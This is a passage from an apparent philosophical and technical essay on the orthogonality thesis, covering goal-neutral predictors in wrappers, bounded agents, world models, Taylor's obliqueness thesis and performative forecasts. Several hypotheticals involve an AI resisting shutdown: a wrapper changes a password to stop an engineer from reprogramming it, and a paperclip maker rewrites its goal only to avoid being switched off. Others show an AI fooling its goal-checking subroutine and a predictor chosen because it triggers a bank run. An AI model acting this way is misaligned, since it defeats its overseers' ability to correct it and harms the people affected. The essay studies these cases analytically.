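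The bookkeeper fails this test for the employer's goal, because a desire for wages also explains the resignation letter. An oracle likewise fails it for the goal of making paperclips. In a comment on Soares's essay, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asks what happens when a system good at finding actions that maximise X gets a question about Y instead. If it answers equally well, it has a general skill at working out consequences, and supposing that it wants X explains nothing. Another commenter suggests drawing a box around the language model, then a larger one around both the model and the software that keeps asking it what to do next. The larger box may contain a worrying goal even if the smaller one doesn't. On this test, the goal belongs to the composite system.

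Armstrong's gun wielder, the subroutine that threatens the rest of the AI into pursuing G, is a less clear case. He notes that the subroutine need not be particularly intelligent, because it only has to recognise progress. But if the rest of the AI is much cleverer, it might find fooling the subroutine easier than achieving G. The best explanation of its behaviour would then be that it wants good readings. Armstrong's corporation, which rewards the rest of the AI through an internal channel, has the same weakness. A goal-neutral oracle has no reason to fool anyone, so it is a better example for defenders of the thesis than either of these.

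**Integration.** Armstrong expects that a threatened part resembling a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to sympathise with their captors. The gun wielder would then be unnecessary. This suggests a practical version of the test, which is to remove whatever supplies the goal and see whether the rest still pursues it. A bookkeeper who comes in unpaid on Sunday to find a missing penny passes. The oracle fails, because without the wrapper it only answers questions. But the test can be too harsh, since few human goals would survive if a surgeon removed everything in the brain that sustained them.

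Training may integrate a goal into a system better than a wrapper does, but that goal may not be the one the trainer intended. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt that function as its goal. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is the kind of process that gives rise to goals, and that supervised learning, in which it learns from correct examples, is not. An account based on learning would give little reason to treat an objective written into a wrapper as the system's own goal.

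On a stricter view, a system has a goal only if it really cares about it. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, proposes that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones. It adds that systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, seem to lack this structure and have no "skin in the game", and that a system indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool. Whether a system cares about its goal matters for whether it has interests of its own, but a composite system can defend its goal without caring about it.

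**Persistence.** Suppose an engineer plans to switch the paperclip factory to staples tomorrow. The predictor estimates that the factory will make 100 more paperclips if the composite system does nothing and 900 if it changes the password. A wrapper that picks the option with the most predicted paperclips will change the password. The system only needs to have the password change on its list of options and a predictor that can forecast what the engineer will do, so nobody has to program it to value its own goal.

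Christiano thinks arguments about AI risk depend on a kind of wanting that a system lacks if a user can change what it "wants" with a different prompt. He accuses people of defining wanting so broadly that any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it, and then claiming that the system will undermine its safety tests.

Armstrong describes a case in which a goal is pursued without any mind keeping it. A humane AI might agree to work towards G for a day in return for a large enough reward afterwards. Its operators could switch it off that evening without giving the reward, then start a fresh copy the next morning with the same offer. They would get steady progress towards G, although every copy cared about people rather than G. So an arrangement that fails both integration and persistence can still push the world towards G.

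### The Chinese room and Otto's notebook

*Agents and Philosophy* calls John Searle's Chinese room the most influential thought experiment in the philosophy of AI. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer questions written in Chinese. His answers are excellent, but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The systems reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. A defender of the composite system can make the same argument about goals. The wrapper can't predict and the predictor doesn't have the goal of making paperclips, but the whole system can predict and has that goal.

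Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Similarly, a language model could follow an instruction to list options, forecast the paperclips from each and choose the option with the highest forecast. The wrapper would then be inside the model's processing, but it wouldn't follow that the model had started to want paperclips.

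The analogy fails in two places. First, Searle was asking about understanding, which he thought perfect behaviour could not guarantee, whereas having a goal in Armstrong's sense depends largely on what a system reliably brings about. Second, the man in the room has goals of his own. He may get bored and leave, so he is more like the threatened part of Armstrong's gun-wielder AI than like a goal-neutral predictor.

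The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended a different way of joining parts into one mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, because he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. By the same reasoning, if an agent consulted an oracle at every decision and trusted its answers, the oracle's knowledge could count as the agent's own.

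Comparing the predictor to Otto's notebook works fairly well for a human-level AI that already has goal G. It works badly for a bare wrapper, which, unlike Otto, has no existing mind for the notebook to extend. Reversing the comparison, so that the predictor is Otto and the objective is a line in his notebook, doesn't help much either. Some agents built on language models do keep their "desires" as sentences in a file, but a goal-neutral predictor doesn't accept those sentences as its own view, the way Otto accepts what he has written.

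### How beliefs and goals can trade places

Two agents with different beliefs and goals can still make all the same choices. Suppose a company can send steel to its paperclip factory by lorry or by train. The lorry brings enough for 900 paperclips if the road is open and 100 if it is flooded. The train brings enough for 400 either way.

One agent thinks a flood has a probability of 1/2 and values every paperclip equally. A second thinks the probability is 2/3, but values a paperclip half as much if there is a flood as it does if there isn't.

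| Agent | Probability of flood | Value of a paperclip in a flood | Expected score, lorry | Expected score, train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1/2 | 1 | 500 | 400 |
| Two | 2/3 | 1/2 | 333 | 267 |

Both choose the lorry. The second agent's scores are two-thirds of the first agent's, and this would be true of any other delivery plan as well, so no plan can separate them. In general, let *P*(*w*) be the probability of a state of the world *w*, and *U*(*a*, *w*) the value of taking action *a* in that state. Pick any positive multiplier *m*(*w*) for each state and define

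$$P'(w)=\frac{m(w)\,P(w)}{K},\qquad U'(a,w)=\frac{U(a,w)}{m(w)},$$

where *K* is the sum of *m*(*w*)*P*(*w*) over all states and keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. The multipliers cancel:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

Every action's score changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the example, *m* is 1 for an open road and 2 for a flood, so *K* is 1.5. The match also holds after new evidence, provided both agents update their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

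Behaviour alone therefore doesn't determine which part of an agent is prediction and which is its goal. We could even describe all agents as wanting the same thing, a high value of some number, and differing only in their beliefs about which outcomes produce it. Some critics use this to argue against strong orthogonality. They say that beliefs plainly don't vary independently of intelligence, so if beliefs and values are interchangeable, values probably don't either. This argument is weak because evidence may never settle some of an agent's beliefs, and those could vary as freely as any goal.

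The duality is a bigger problem for the claim that the relocation objection identifies a natural boundary. Premise 2 places the goal in the wrapper because the builder's plans do, and someone watching the factory could not work out those plans. But defenders of the orthogonality thesis also rely on the plans when they say that two composite systems share a predictor and differ only in their goals.

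Calibration is another kind of evidence. If the road floods on half of all similar days, the second agent's predictor is badly calibrated. Researchers can also examine a system's internal activity. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered internal activity that seemed to represent the board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. That is good evidence of something belief-like. Finding a goal in the same way would take an experiment that changed what a system aimed at without changing its forecasts.

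### Fixed goals and changing minds

A wrapper with a fixed objective is also an odd model of human intelligence, the only general intelligence we know well. Critics of the wrapper picture point out that people have no outermost loop that directs all their skills towards one permanent goal. A child who loves spaceships may grow up to love engineering and later theoretical physics. As people understand more, they find different things to love, and most welcome such changes. A wrapper's objective stays the same however much the predictor learns.

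These critics conclude that high capability does not require a fixed goal. Humans became far more capable than other apes without one, and ordinary machine-learning models mostly lack one too. AlphaGo is a partial exception because its builders put a neural network inside a search for winning moves, but the network plays well even without the search.

The usual reply is that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain why in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. If a paperclip maker considers switching to thumbtacks, it has to judge both goals by the number of paperclips, the only standard it has, so it will probably keep its old goal. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he doesn't want the murders that would follow.

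This is a good argument about agents that already have a settled final goal, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to form one, which is what the critics were asking. Some of their opponents add that a powerful AI without a fixed goal may eventually build an AI that has one, because AIs with fixed goals are so effective at getting things done. That may be true, but it is a prediction about what AIs will choose to build. Weak orthogonality needs neither argument, since it requires only that some agent with each goal be possible, not that such an agent be typical.

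Miller and colleagues also describe cases in which the reasoning behind goal preservation supports changing the goal. Suppose a paperclip maker expects to produce 1,000 paperclips if it keeps running, but thinks there is a 90% chance that its programmers will switch it off first, so its expected output is 100. It could promise to look after the programmers' interests, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. If it visibly rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and the programmers, they may let it run, and it may still make 500 paperclips. By the standard of its old goal, it should therefore make the change.

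They set three conditions that are likely to cover most such cases. The AI must expect that changing its goal would better serve its present one, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partially. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal. One with a few powerful neighbours will probably make some changes, and one in ruthless competition may give up almost all of its original goal to survive. The changes depend on what the AI is clever enough to see, so its intelligence affects its goal.

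Miller and colleagues say that these cases count against the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence in every environment. The cases do not count against the claim that each combination is possible in some environment. A composite system can make the same trade, because the wrapper can score rewriting the objective like any other option. A separate, readable objective might make the change easier for others to check, but they would still have to trust that the predictor had no goals of its own.

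### What a moral internalist can accept

Moral internalism links moral judgement with motivation. Yudkowsky says the usual version links them within a single speaker, so if I say something is right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. This version is compatible with orthogonality. What he calls universalist moral internalism conflicts with orthogonality, because it holds that what is right must motivate anyone who understands it. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading-group post, the philosopher John Danaher grants that a paperclip-maximising superintelligence seems logically consistent, but then raises an objection of this universalist kind.

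A universalist internalist can accept the composite system without revising their view. Even if the predictor could forecast everything people will ever say about cruelty, that would not amount to grasping that cruelty is wrong. The wrapper doesn't grasp it either, because it only compares numbers. So nothing in the system both grasps a moral truth and remains unmoved by it. In a unified mind, whose understanding and motivation belong together, the internalist still expects moral understanding to override conflicting motivations. This supports premise 3 of the relocation objection, which is otherwise unsupported.

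Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maker only has to answer factual questions about paperclips. If it rewrites its own code, it estimates how many paperclips the new code would lead to, without considering whether the code is justified. The machine never considers morality, so it doesn't disagree with us about it. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence about whether human life is valuable, and accepting that such a machine is possible does not commit anyone to moral relativism.

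He allows the internalist to say that this machine doesn't "truly understand" goodness, but points out that it could still predict what people say and think about goodness with extreme accuracy, and could still build structures around stars to capture their energy. Refusing to call it "intelligent" wouldn't make it less powerful. The internalist can therefore keep their definition of moral understanding only by giving up the prediction that a very capable machine would treat people well.

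An internalist who wants to keep that prediction has to say something more definite. They could claim that nobody can forecast human behaviour very well without grasping moral truths. Grasping them would then motivate the predictor itself, so it would no longer be goal-neutral. Armstrong's reply to claims of convergence applies here too, since builders with immoral aims would know of the danger and use every trick they had to prevent it. The internalist could instead claim, as Yudkowsky also lists as a possibility, that indifference to morality requires a blind spot that makes a mind worse at planning. This is a claim about capability rather than about the word "understand", and it could turn out to be false.

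## Theory of bounded agents: what goal-neutral prediction costs

AIXI can consider every possible plan because it has unlimited computation. A bounded agent, meaning one with limited computation, memory and data, has to take shortcuts, and many good shortcuts depend on the goal. Strong orthogonality can still hold if every goal has its own shortcuts. It fails if some goals have none, because an agent with such a goal would be less capable than the goal's difficulty alone would explain.

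### Searching through plans

Suppose a factory makes one decision a day for 12 days and has ten options each day. There are 10¹² possible plans. If the predictor takes a millisecond to forecast the result of each plan, checking them all takes about 32 years. A builder can avoid this by adding a proposer, a component that keeps only two promising options each day. That leaves 2¹² = 4,096 plans, which the predictor can check in about four seconds.

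The proposer has to use the objective to select options. If it kept two options at random at each step, the best plan would have a one in five chance of surviving each step and about one chance in 244 million of surviving all 12. A proposer tuned to select options like buying steel and hiring machinists will find good plans for making paperclips, but it will discard every plan that starts with planting saplings. If the builder changes the objective from paperclips to trees but keeps this proposer, the system will choose whichever of 4,096 paperclip plans leaves the most trees standing. It will be bad at reaching its new goal even though its forecasts are as accurate as before.

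So some of the system's competence is specific to a particular goal, and how much depends on the proposer. A proposer could take the objective as an input, just as a business consultant can suggest sensible first steps for either a bakery or a tree nursery. But it would need to know about both kinds of business, while a specialised proposer needs to know about only one.

The figure of 10¹² also overstates the computation needed when many plans lead to the same state. If the factory has only 1,000 possible states, a planner can work backwards from the last day, recording the best score available from each state. This takes 12 × 1,000 × 10 = 120,000 calculations, and the same method works for any objective that scores states and actions day by day. It becomes impractical when the number of states is also very large, as it is in most real settings.

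*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* bases its case against orthogonality on combinatorial explosion. A chess player with about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns has about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. A language model writing 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers. A mind that works in the real world therefore needs rules of thumb for judging whether each step goes in the right direction, and the paper treats these judgements as values. It argues that an AI guided only by a paperclip count would lack these judgements. Such an AI would have to list every possible obstacle, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, then every remedy, then every way the remedies might interfere with each other, as when replacing wood with metal stops termites but allows rust. According to the paper, language models avoid this because they have learned from human writing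 which next steps are plausible, and they absorbed human values along with that sense of plausibility.

The paper is right that an agent needs some way to ignore most of its options. But judging that a step is likely to help is different from having a final goal. A chess engine ignores most moves because they tend to lose, and it needs no goal except winning. A paperclip maker could similarly learn that rust matters and nesting birds usually don't. Ordinary paperclip companies face the same obstacles and manage without a complete list of them.

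The argument is stronger when limited to systems that learn their rules of thumb from human writing. People have written far more about running hospitals than about converting a planet into paperclips, so these systems may start with better judgement about familiar goals. That would give some goals an advantage over others, although practice at the unfamiliar goals could reduce it.

### Learning before anyone has chosen a goal

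A bounded predictor also has to decide what to learn about. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much more data an agent needs if it must prepare for any objective. Their agent explores a world with *S* states and *A* actions, in episodes of *H* steps, without rewards. After exploring, it receives an objective and must use only the data it has already collected to find a policy that scores within ε of the best possible.

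An agent that knows its one objective from the start needs a number of episodes roughly proportional to *SAH*²/ε². Jin and colleagues prove that gathering data good enough for every objective takes at least a number proportional to *S*²*AH*²/ε², which is *S* times as many. In a world with 1,000 states, if one known objective takes 10,000 episodes, preparing for any objective takes around 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves a similar lower bound for worlds whose rules can change from step to step. In those worlds both requirements are *H* times larger, so they still differ by a factor of *S*.

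The gap arises because a learner preparing for every objective must prepare for the one that best exploits the errors in its data. Suppose a machine drops parcels at random into 1,000 bins, all equally likely, and a learner who doesn't know the probabilities watches 10,000 parcels fall. If someone announces beforehand that 500 particular bins pay £1 per parcel, the learner's estimate of the average payment will typically be within about half a penny. But if someone reads the learner's records first and then chooses to pay £1 only for bins that received more than 10 parcels, the learner's estimate will be about 12.5 pence too high. To reduce that error to half a penny, the learner would need to watch about 625 times as many parcels.

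Jin and colleagues left open whether an agent would need less data to prepare for a short list of objectives. It needs much less. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) showed that preparing for *N* tasks multiplies the data needed by only about log *N*, even if the agent sees no rewards while exploring, whereas learning each task separately would multiply it by *N*. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) then reduced the data needed to the minimum possible, up to logarithmic factors, for lists that are not too long compared with the size of the world.

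Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that knows all *M* objectives before it explores. It tries policies for different objectives, pools what it learns about the world, and prioritizes the objectives whose best scores are still uncertain. This takes about log *M* times as much data as learning one objective, without the large initial amount of data that some earlier methods need. They also prove that the extra factor can't generally be smaller than the lesser of log *M* and *S*, the number of states. For a world with 1,000 states, the data requirements are roughly as follows.

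| What the data must be good enough for | Data needed, compared with one known objective |
|---|---|
| One known objective | 1 |
| A million known objectives | about 14 times |
| Any objective, even one that exploits errors in the data | about 1,000 times |

A list of objectives would need about e¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with 435 digits, before preparing for it took as many resources as preparing for every possible objective.

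Weak orthogonality needs only one possible agent for each goal, so a single dataset doesn't have to work for all goals at once. Someone who wants a paperclip maker needs only enough data for that goal. Even a builder who gathers the data first and chooses a goal later can manage with close to that amount, provided the choice doesn't depend on the errors in the data. The factor of 1,000 therefore comes from requiring a guarantee that covers every goal at once, which few builders would need.

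None of these formulas includes the content of the objective. In the worst case, an objective that rewards cruelty needs no more data than one that rewards kindness. Some objectives may still be harder than others in a particular world, but the theory's standard for success is easy to meet for some of the hard ones. Because rewards at each step must lie between 0 and 1, the agent can neglect states it can hardly ever reach. Jin and colleagues describe a toy world with a state that no policy reaches with a probability above one in a million. If an objective gave a reward only there, almost any policy would count as close to optimal, because even the best one would almost always fail. The results also cover only worlds with few enough states to list.

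### What a small predictor can leave out

Even with unlimited data, a predictor with limited memory cannot represent everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a predictor should represent only what its user needs for planning.

Planning often relies on a calculation called a Bellman update, which scores a state by its immediate reward plus the value of wherever the agent goes next:

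$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big].$$

Here π is a policy, *A* is the action it chooses, *r* is the reward, *S*′ is the next state, *v* is the current estimate of each state's value, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value estimates if they yield the same result in this calculation for all of them, even if the models differ in every other way.

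For example, suppose a lorry is taking steel to the paperclip factory, and four kinds of weather are possible.

| Weather | True probability | Small model's probability | Paperclips | Saplings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.4 | 0.5 | 900 | 800 |
| Frost | 0.1 | 0 | 900 | 10 |
| Flood | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100 | 800 |
| Snow | 0.2 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

The small model leaves out frost and snow but still predicts the correct average of 500 paperclips, because paperclips depend only on whether the lorry gets through. It predicts an average of 800 saplings, though, when the true average is 563.

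Grimm and colleagues tested their principle in three small environments: finding a way through four rooms, catching a falling object and balancing a pole on a cart. They collected data by acting at random, then trained models of limited capacity in two ways. Some models learned to make the observed transitions as probable as possible, which is the usual method and ignores how the model will be used. The others, the value-equivalent models, learned to get the Bellman updates right. Agents that planned with the value-equivalent models did better, especially when the models had very little capacity. The usual method can miss a model that would be perfect for planning because it uses capacity on things the planner doesn't need. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the same criticism of classical model learning. Grimm and colleagues suggest that their principle also helps explain the success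 of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

Under a tight memory limit, the best paperclip maker may not be a goal-neutral predictor in a wrapper, because its forecasts depend on its objective, which violates the first condition for goal-neutrality. Taylor's additive formula also fails. The intelligence and the goal can share parts, so the whole agent can need less than the sum of the two.

But strong orthogonality rules out only a need for extra resources, so an agent that needs fewer doesn't conflict with it. The paperclip maker can leave frost out of its predictions, and an agent that grows trees can leave out whether the lorry arrives. The experiments give no sign that only certain kinds of goal let an agent save resources this way, although they all used simple tasks.

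### Why general agents need general predictors

These savings shrink as an agent takes on more goals. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value estimates to the requirement can only reduce the set of acceptable models, and eventually only the true model remains. In a world with ten states and four actions, a model that must suit every policy and three independent value estimates can still vary in up to 280 dimensions. Each further independent estimate reduces that limit by 40, so with ten estimates it reaches zero.

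An agent can contain a world model even if nobody gave it one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) remarks that even a policy, which only chooses actions, can contain a model implicitly. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently general agent must contain one, and they show how to extract it by giving the agent various goals and observing its actions.

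Suppose a press jams in 30% of its runs, and an experimenter wants to learn this rate from a robot that works with the press. The robot succeeds if it pushes a red button and the press then jams at most *k* times in the next 100 runs, or if it pushes a blue button and the press then jams more than *k* times. If *k* is 10, a competent robot pushes the blue button, because more than ten jams are very likely. If *k* is 50, it pushes the red one. By trying different values of *k*, the experimenter finds that the robot switches at about 30, and so learns that the probability of a jam is about 0.3 without asking the robot for a probability or looking inside it.

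The theorem covers agents that can pursue sequences of up to *n* sub-goals and whose success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, the extracted estimate satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.3 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 sub-goals, and about 0.007 if it can handle sequences of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences. However, its estimates of very small probabilities can still be far off relative to the true values.

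Richens and colleagues' result doesn't cover myopic agents, which pursue only goals they can achieve with their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely it is, so nobody can recover useful probabilities from its choices. The result also depends on the assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of its world and doesn't act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions and shows that a less general agent already contains a model.

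If a general agent exists, a builder could extract its knowledge of the world and use it to plan for any other goal, which would help defenders of the wrapper construction. But the theorem can't settle whether intelligence can serve arbitrary goals, because it assumes an agent that competently pursues whatever goals the experimenter gives it, and skeptics will doubt that such an agent is possible. The theorem also doesn't directly cover an agent that has one final goal and ignores every request to pursue another.

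A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips on a very large scale has to mine ore, negotiate with suppliers, repair computers and do research. If it handles a wide enough range of these tasks, it needs much of the same knowledge as an agent with a different final goal. Specialised predictors should therefore save a lot of resources for a simple factory controller but relatively few for a superintelligent paperclip maker.

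### Is generality too expensive?

*orthogonality is expensive* argues that engineers usually have good reasons to avoid a clean split between predictor, planner and objective. Planning from scratch at every step is slow, so they do the planning in advance by training a policy. The policy responds quickly but may be useless for another objective. Training can also discard facts that had no bearing on the original reward, and nobody can recover them from the policy.

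Training a policy to replace search saves computing only if the objective lasts long enough. Suppose a full search takes four seconds per decision, a trained policy takes a millisecond, and the training takes four million seconds of computing. The policy makes up for its training after about a million decisions. If the objective changes every thousand decisions and each change requires a new policy, training always uses more computing than it saves. Training therefore suits a paperclip maker whose goal never changes far better than a general assistant that serves a different person every few minutes.

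The essay concludes that full separation lies at one end of a trade-off between generality and efficiency, and that both brains and neural networks lie somewhere in the middle. According to the essay, the important unknown is how steep the trade-off is at high levels of capability. A single general system might dominate if generality sacrifices little efficiency at those levels, whereas there might be many narrow systems if it sacrifices a lot. That is a useful question about the future of AI, but a world of narrow systems could still include ones with almost any goals.

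A more optimistic view of generality relies on goal-completeness. A goal-complete AI accepts any goal as input and effectively steers the world towards it. Proponents of this view compare such an AI to a universal computer. Early video games such as Breakout ran on circuits designed for one game, but general-purpose chips soon became so cheap and reliable that manufacturers now put them in toothbrushes. Proponents expect AI to develop the same way, from systems for particular tasks to systems that can pursue any goal.

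Critics answer with a no-free-lunch theorem. If every possible scoring function is equally likely, no search method does better on average than blind search. Most possible goals specify an arbitrary position for every atom in the universe. The critics say that, averaged over all such goals, a superintelligence does no better than a machine that acts at random.

This goes further than the theorem allows. Suppose three plans lead to three different outcomes, and each outcome is either acceptable or unacceptable under a given goal, which makes eight possible goals. If a searcher can discover whether a plan is acceptable only by trying it, no search order is better than another, because the results so far reveal nothing about the remaining plans. But a composite system has an explicit objective and can predict where each plan leads. It can choose an acceptable plan for seven of the eight goals,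 failing only when no outcome is acceptable, whereas a random choice succeeds half the time.

The theorem matters again when there are too many plans to check. If the scores have no pattern, the proposer can do no better than choosing 4,096 of the 10¹² plans at random to examine. Yudkowsky's cryptographic hash goal is an example. The theorem therefore excludes the goals that strong orthogonality already treats as too hard for anyone.

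Defenders of goal-completeness reply that we don't judge computers by their average performance over all possible programs, since most of those would print very long strings of random digits. That is fair, but it still leaves them without an exact definition. A machine that tries random actions may eventually reach almost any achievable goal, so the definition has to specify what it means to pursue a goal "effectively". People can work towards a wide variety of goals they can describe, which makes broad competence a realistic aim but doesn't show that it extends to all goals.

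### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Taylor thinks orthogonality has a deeper problem than the resources it requires. According to Taylor's obliqueness thesis, greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same values, so strong orthogonality and diagonality are both false. Taylor guesses that the true relationship between intelligence and values is only three degrees from diagonal, but adds that it is unclear what this number measures.

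One of Taylor's arguments is that values and intelligence are not independent, because consistent preferences tend to go with high intelligence and inconsistent ones with low intelligence. Perfect Bayesian beliefs and perfectly consistent preferences require too much computation for any agent in a complicated world. A very intelligent agent will come closer to both than an agent of modest intelligence, partly because others can exploit inconsistent preferences. If an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement, a trader can lead it around the circle forever and collect three pence each time. Taylor thinks the argument also casts doubt on weak orthogonality, because very inconsistent values would limit how intelligent an agent could be.

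This is a good argument about the form of an agent's preferences, but it gives little information about their content. Wanting as many paperclips as possible, up to some limit, is consistent, and so is wanting as little suffering as possible. A superintelligent agent probably couldn't prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. Such circular preferences would be exceptions to "more or less any final goal", but ruling them out doesn't make any consistent goal harder to pursue.

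Taylor's argument from logical induction is more interesting because it concerns whether the goal would stay the same while the agent thought about it. Logical induction is an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which the traders are computer programs and a theorem prover settles the bets. Over time the market's probabilities become more consistent. Some statements can never be proved or disproved from the chosen axioms, and their final probabilities depend partly on where the algorithm started.

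Taylor compares undecidable statements to values. The algorithm can settle on different probabilities for these statements, so it gives no support to diagonality. But the probabilities also change as the algorithm reasons, because they have to fit with its other beliefs, and it is hard to tell in advance which statements are undecidable. For both reasons, nobody can separate the value-like beliefs from the rest at the start. If an agent used such an algorithm to judge how much outcomes are worth, those judgements would also change as it reasoned.

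For example, an agent might give a score of 10 to "a million paperclips" and 8 to "ten thousand boxes of a hundred paperclips". Once it works out that both describe the same number of paperclips, it has to change at least one score. On Taylor's view, this is a small change in values caused by better reasoning, and a highly intelligent agent would make many larger ones. More intelligent people notice symmetries that others miss, and they often adjust their values to fit. New physical theories have a similar effect, because the agent has to reinterpret an objective stated in old terms to fit the new theory.

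A builder can avoid the inconsistency in the example by writing the objective as a program that counts paperclips. The agent would still be uncertain about the program's output, but thinking would improve its estimate of the count without changing the program. Taylor doubts that realistic agents can, in general, keep their objectives separate from their reasoning in this way. Human values don't appear to occupy a separate part of the brain, which supports Taylor's view. On the other hand, logical induction is too slow to run on problems of any significant size, so we can't use it to measure how much this separation would reduce an agent's performance. Taylor also says that the arguments on both sides aren't mathematically rigorous.

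### Would someone paid to do it face the same costs?

Yudkowsky has a general reply to arguments of this kind. If aliens paid us for every paperclip, we would need good proposers, useful data and a decent model of the world, and we would face the obstacles that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* lists. Anyone making paperclips would have these difficulties, whatever their motive, so the difficulties don't count against the possibility of an agent that makes paperclips for their own sake.

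He makes the same reply to the objection that a paperclip maker would lack curiosity, and so would ignore electromagnetism and lose out to agents that enjoy physics. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker will realise this at least as well as the critic does, and can do the research without valuing knowledge for its own sake. This reply works for agents that can foresee when research will help. A more limited agent might do better with a built-in love of discovery, because it can't always predict the benefit. It could have that love alongside its love of paperclips, but paperclips would no longer be its only final goal.

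The reply works well for search, data and memory requirements. An agent that makes paperclips for pay may even need the larger model, because it also has to keep track of its wages. The reply is weaker against Taylor's argument about changing values. Taylor points out that we would revise our beliefs about the aliens as we became more intelligent, including what they count as a paperclip. But there would still be a fact about what they pay for, and we could ask them or see which objects earned money. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has nobody to ask. If a new theory of physics makes the word "paperclip" unclear, the agent has to extend its own standard, and that standard may not determine how.

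This could make some goals harder to keep than others. Goals about sensor readings are easy to carry over into a new theory, while goals about everyday objects or human welfare may be difficult. If so, the difficulty depends on how easily a goal can be restated in new terms, which has little to do with how wise or kind the goal is.

Yudkowsky reports a related suggestion from Christiano that only some goals may stay stable as a powerful bounded system changes itself, and that goals friendly to human beings may not be among them. Christiano does not consider this the most likely outcome but gives it a significant probability. Such a system may need to keep retraining parts of itself, and it would have to check that the new parts still served its goal. Checking them against a camera's paperclip count is fairly easy, but checking them against the real number of paperclips, or against how well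 people's lives are going, is much harder.

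## Theory of predictors: whether prediction brings goals of its own

The constructions so far assume that a goal-neutral predictor is available, but training might not produce one. It could reward forecasts for changing the events they describe, or it could produce a predictor that contains an agent.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is performative if making it changes the probability of the event it describes. Suppose a newspaper's AI announces the probability of a run on a local bank, and savers read the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If it announces 0.20, most savers stay calm and the real probability is 0.20. If it announces 0.97, they rush to the bank and the real probability is 0.97. Both forecasts are self-fulfilling, because publishing either one makes it accurate.

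Developers often train predictors to minimise log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to whatever happened. If the paper announces *p* and the real probability then becomes *f*(*p*), the expected loss is

$$L(p)=-f(p)\ln p-\big(1-f(p)\big)\ln\big(1-p\big).$$

The expected loss is 0.50 for the first forecast and 0.13 for the second, because a nearly certain event is easier to forecast than an uncertain one. A selection process that compares the two by expected loss picks the second, which causes a bank run, although nobody gave the process an objective about banks.

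The process has to score each forecast against what happens after the announcement. Suppose a company tries two versions of its predictor in many similar towns and keeps the one with the lower average loss. The company will probably keep the version that announces 0.97, even if neither version can represent its own effect on savers. Training on an archive of past bank runs is different because the new predictor's outputs can't alter the archive. The probability of a run is then a fixed number *q*, and the expected loss is lowest when *p* = *q*. If *q* is 0.20, announcing 0.97 has an expected loss of 2.81, compared with 0.50 for announcing 0.20.

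Proper scoring rules give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Most work on these rules assumes that forecasts can't affect outcomes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956.

Without that assumption, the best-scoring forecast may be inaccurate. Suppose the probability of a run is 22.5% plus a quarter of whatever the paper announces. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 30%. If the paper announces 20%, the real probability is 27.5%. The Brier score penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome, and the expected penalty is 0.205 for announcing 20%, compared with 0.210 for the accurate forecast of 30%. Announcing 20% makes a run slightly less likely and the outcome therefore more predictable, which lowers the expected penalty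 by more than the forecast's error raises it.

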